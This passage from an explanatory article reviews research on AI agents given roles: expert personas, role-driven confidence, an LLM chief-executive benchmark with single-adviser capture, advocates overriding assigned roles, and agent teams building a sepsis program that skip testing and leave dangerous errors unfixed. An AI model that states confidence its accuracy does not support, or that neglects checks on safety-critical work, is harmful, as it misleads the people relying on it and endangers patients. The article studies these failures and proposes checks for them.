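The results in favour of expert roles mostly concern advice. The fuller role raised the average score from 4.39 to 4.46 in medicine and from 4.39 to 4.45 in psychology. It also did slightly better on questions from people who wanted guidance, such as someone who gets chest pain on the stairs, but worse on questions that asked for an explanation (4.32 compared with 4.44). This may be because a worried patient benefits from caution and structure, while a student mainly needs a clear account. But the gains are less than a tenth of a point, and the judge was an LLM, which may mistake careful phrasing for medical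 skill.

Hu and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Personas improved their scores in reasoning, coding and science, but an unrelated persona helped about as much as the matching one. The models apparently benefited from a longer prompt rather than from the expertise it described. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which roles improved reasoning, and another that tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

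Most of these models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the loss may differ in size for current ones. Still, a developer has little reason to expect an expert role to supply knowledge. The role is more useful for setting the answer's format, detail and caution. Last year's bookings will improve the answer to the manager's question about March prices far more than an expert role will.

Hu and colleagues also trained models to apply a persona only to the kinds of request where it had helped, and report that this improved style and safety without lowering accuracy. A simpler approach is to get the answer without a role, ask for a rewrite in the expert's tone, and then check that the rewrite hasn't changed any facts.

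### Confidence that comes from the part

An expert role can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions, from high-school to expert level. All three models expressed more confidence when they played an expert and less when they played a layperson, although their accuracy was similar. Demographic roles also had stereotyped effects, such as lower confidence when the models played a woman than when they played other genders.

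A statement such as "I'm 90% sure" may therefore reflect the agent's character more than the chance that its answer is right. The manager can check by asking the same question with the agent in no role, in an expert's role and in a beginner's role. If only the confidence changes, it came from the role. If the answer changes, the manager needs to look at the evidence before acting on any version.

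It also helps to ask about confidence separately. Xu and colleagues used one prompt to ask models how many of ten questions they could answer, and another to get the answers. On expert-level physics, where GPT-4o was right a little over 40% of the time, this reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 43 points to 21. A manager would still be relying on a confidence figure that is off by about 20 points.

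### A chief executive with four advisers

The manager could consult several agents with different roles instead of one expert, and have another agent decide. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent that decides. The model plays the chief executive of an invented company and chooses how much of the budget to move between business units. The company's heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing disagree because each has different priorities and private information. Five models, most of them small, each tried 13 scenarios once.

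The benchmark gives some idea of how a model handles conflicting advice. It doesn't show that assigning roles makes agents give different advice, because the researchers wrote the conflicts into the scenarios and a single model simulated all four advisers and the chief executive together.

In one scenario, the company has about eight months of cash left. Marketing wants to move 20–25% of the budget to a unit whose market is growing fast. Finance warns that a large move could bring a review by lenders, and technology says the unit can't absorb more than 6 percentage points until its infrastructure is ready. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, treating the chance of growth as decisive. Dai and colleagues call this single-advisor capture. Some other plans read like a fair summary of what every adviser wanted but didn't resolve the conflicts between them.

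The most common fault was moving too little money. This finding depends partly on the scoring, which penalises timid plans more heavily than aggressive ones. In the same scenario, two plans that moved 6% and 7% scored lower than two that moved 12% and 14%, although they were closest to the head of technology's limit.

Models could also stick to an old plan for too long. After the market for one unit shrank by 35%, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the budget and defended the unit's long-term potential.

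To check a panel for capture, the manager can remove one adviser's contribution at a time and rerun the decision. If only marketing's absence changes the result, the other advisers aren't influencing it. The manager can also change a fact in the advice. If finance reports two months of cash instead of eight and the plan stays the same, the deciding agent isn't using that advice, even if it acknowledges it.

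### Advocates who change sides

A panel can also fail because its members don't argue for their assigned positions. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system that rates political statements. One model criticises the statement, one stays neutral and one looks for a charitable reading. All three receive the same fact-check. Mistral Large then classified each of their texts by the position it actually took.

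With the system's normal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a charitable text in only 15 of 150 attempts and a critical one in 69. That prompt told the model to put the fact-check first, so the result partly reflects its instructions. When Dietrich then asked for the valid core of a statement even where the fact-check contradicted it, the charitable share rose from 10% to 39%. Mistral Large reached 67% in the same role, but it was also the classifier, so its classifications may have been biased in favor of its own writing.

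The advocates also rated how well the facts supported each statement. The table gives the share of texts that kept to the assigned role at each rating.

| Advocate's rating of the facts | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively distorted | 0% | 31% | 78% |
| Opinion or unverifiable | 51% | 58% | 0% (2 texts) |
| Largely plausible | 100% | 95% | 0% |

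Dietrich calls this pattern Epistemic Role Override, in which a model follows its view of the facts instead of its assigned role when the two conflict. For example, Gemini was told to criticise the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Mainstream economics supports that claim, and Gemini defended it in two of five runs.

The evidence doesn't clearly support Dietrich's conclusion that prompts can't eliminate the problem. A new prompt made a large difference for Claude, while Mistral sometimes stayed charitable even to statements it rated as distorted. The advocates also produced the ratings themselves, so a text and its rating may both reflect the same overall opinion.

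An advocate that won't defend a false claim is arguably behaving well. The harm comes when someone counts its verdict as independent. If the critic and the charitable advocate both reject a statement, it seems that even a sympathetic reader couldn't defend it, but the panel may have had two critics. Before counting votes, the person relying on the panel should check which side each agent argued.

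### How much agreement is worth

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If they share a model and always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their answer is wrong 20% of the time.

Real panels fall somewhere in between, but three copies of one model given the same documents are probably closer to the second case. Using different models should help, though a shared source can still pull them in the same direction. Dietrich's original panel used models from three companies, but every model received the same fact-check.

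The manager can test whether the roles add anything by asking the same model the question several times without roles. If those answers vary about as much as the panel's, the roles have added little beyond different wording. Advice is more likely to be independent if each adviser has some information the rest lack and commits to an answer before seeing the others' answers.

### Making one agent responsible for safety

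Dividing work into roles can leave nobody checking the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

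With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

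Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to try to fix those they did find. Statistically, these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. The model that labelled the behaviors also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviors and outcomes look stronger, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

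The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 32 points |

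The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, but was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Authority over the whole result seems to matter. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

The lead alone had uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement added a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work, though on the news task this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Catching more patients with sepsis also means treating more people who don't have it, at higher cost. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between catching sepsis and avoiding unnecessary treatment as the target, but another operator might reasonably choose a different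 balance.

The Linden could face the same problem if one agent negotiates, another takes payment and a third writes the confirmation. Each could do its job correctly and still leave Ms Novak with a room she can't cancel. The equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent that has her full list of requirements, compares the finished booking with it and can stop the payment. If the log shows that all three agents approved the booking but none made that comparison, their approval is very little evidence that the booking meets her requirements.
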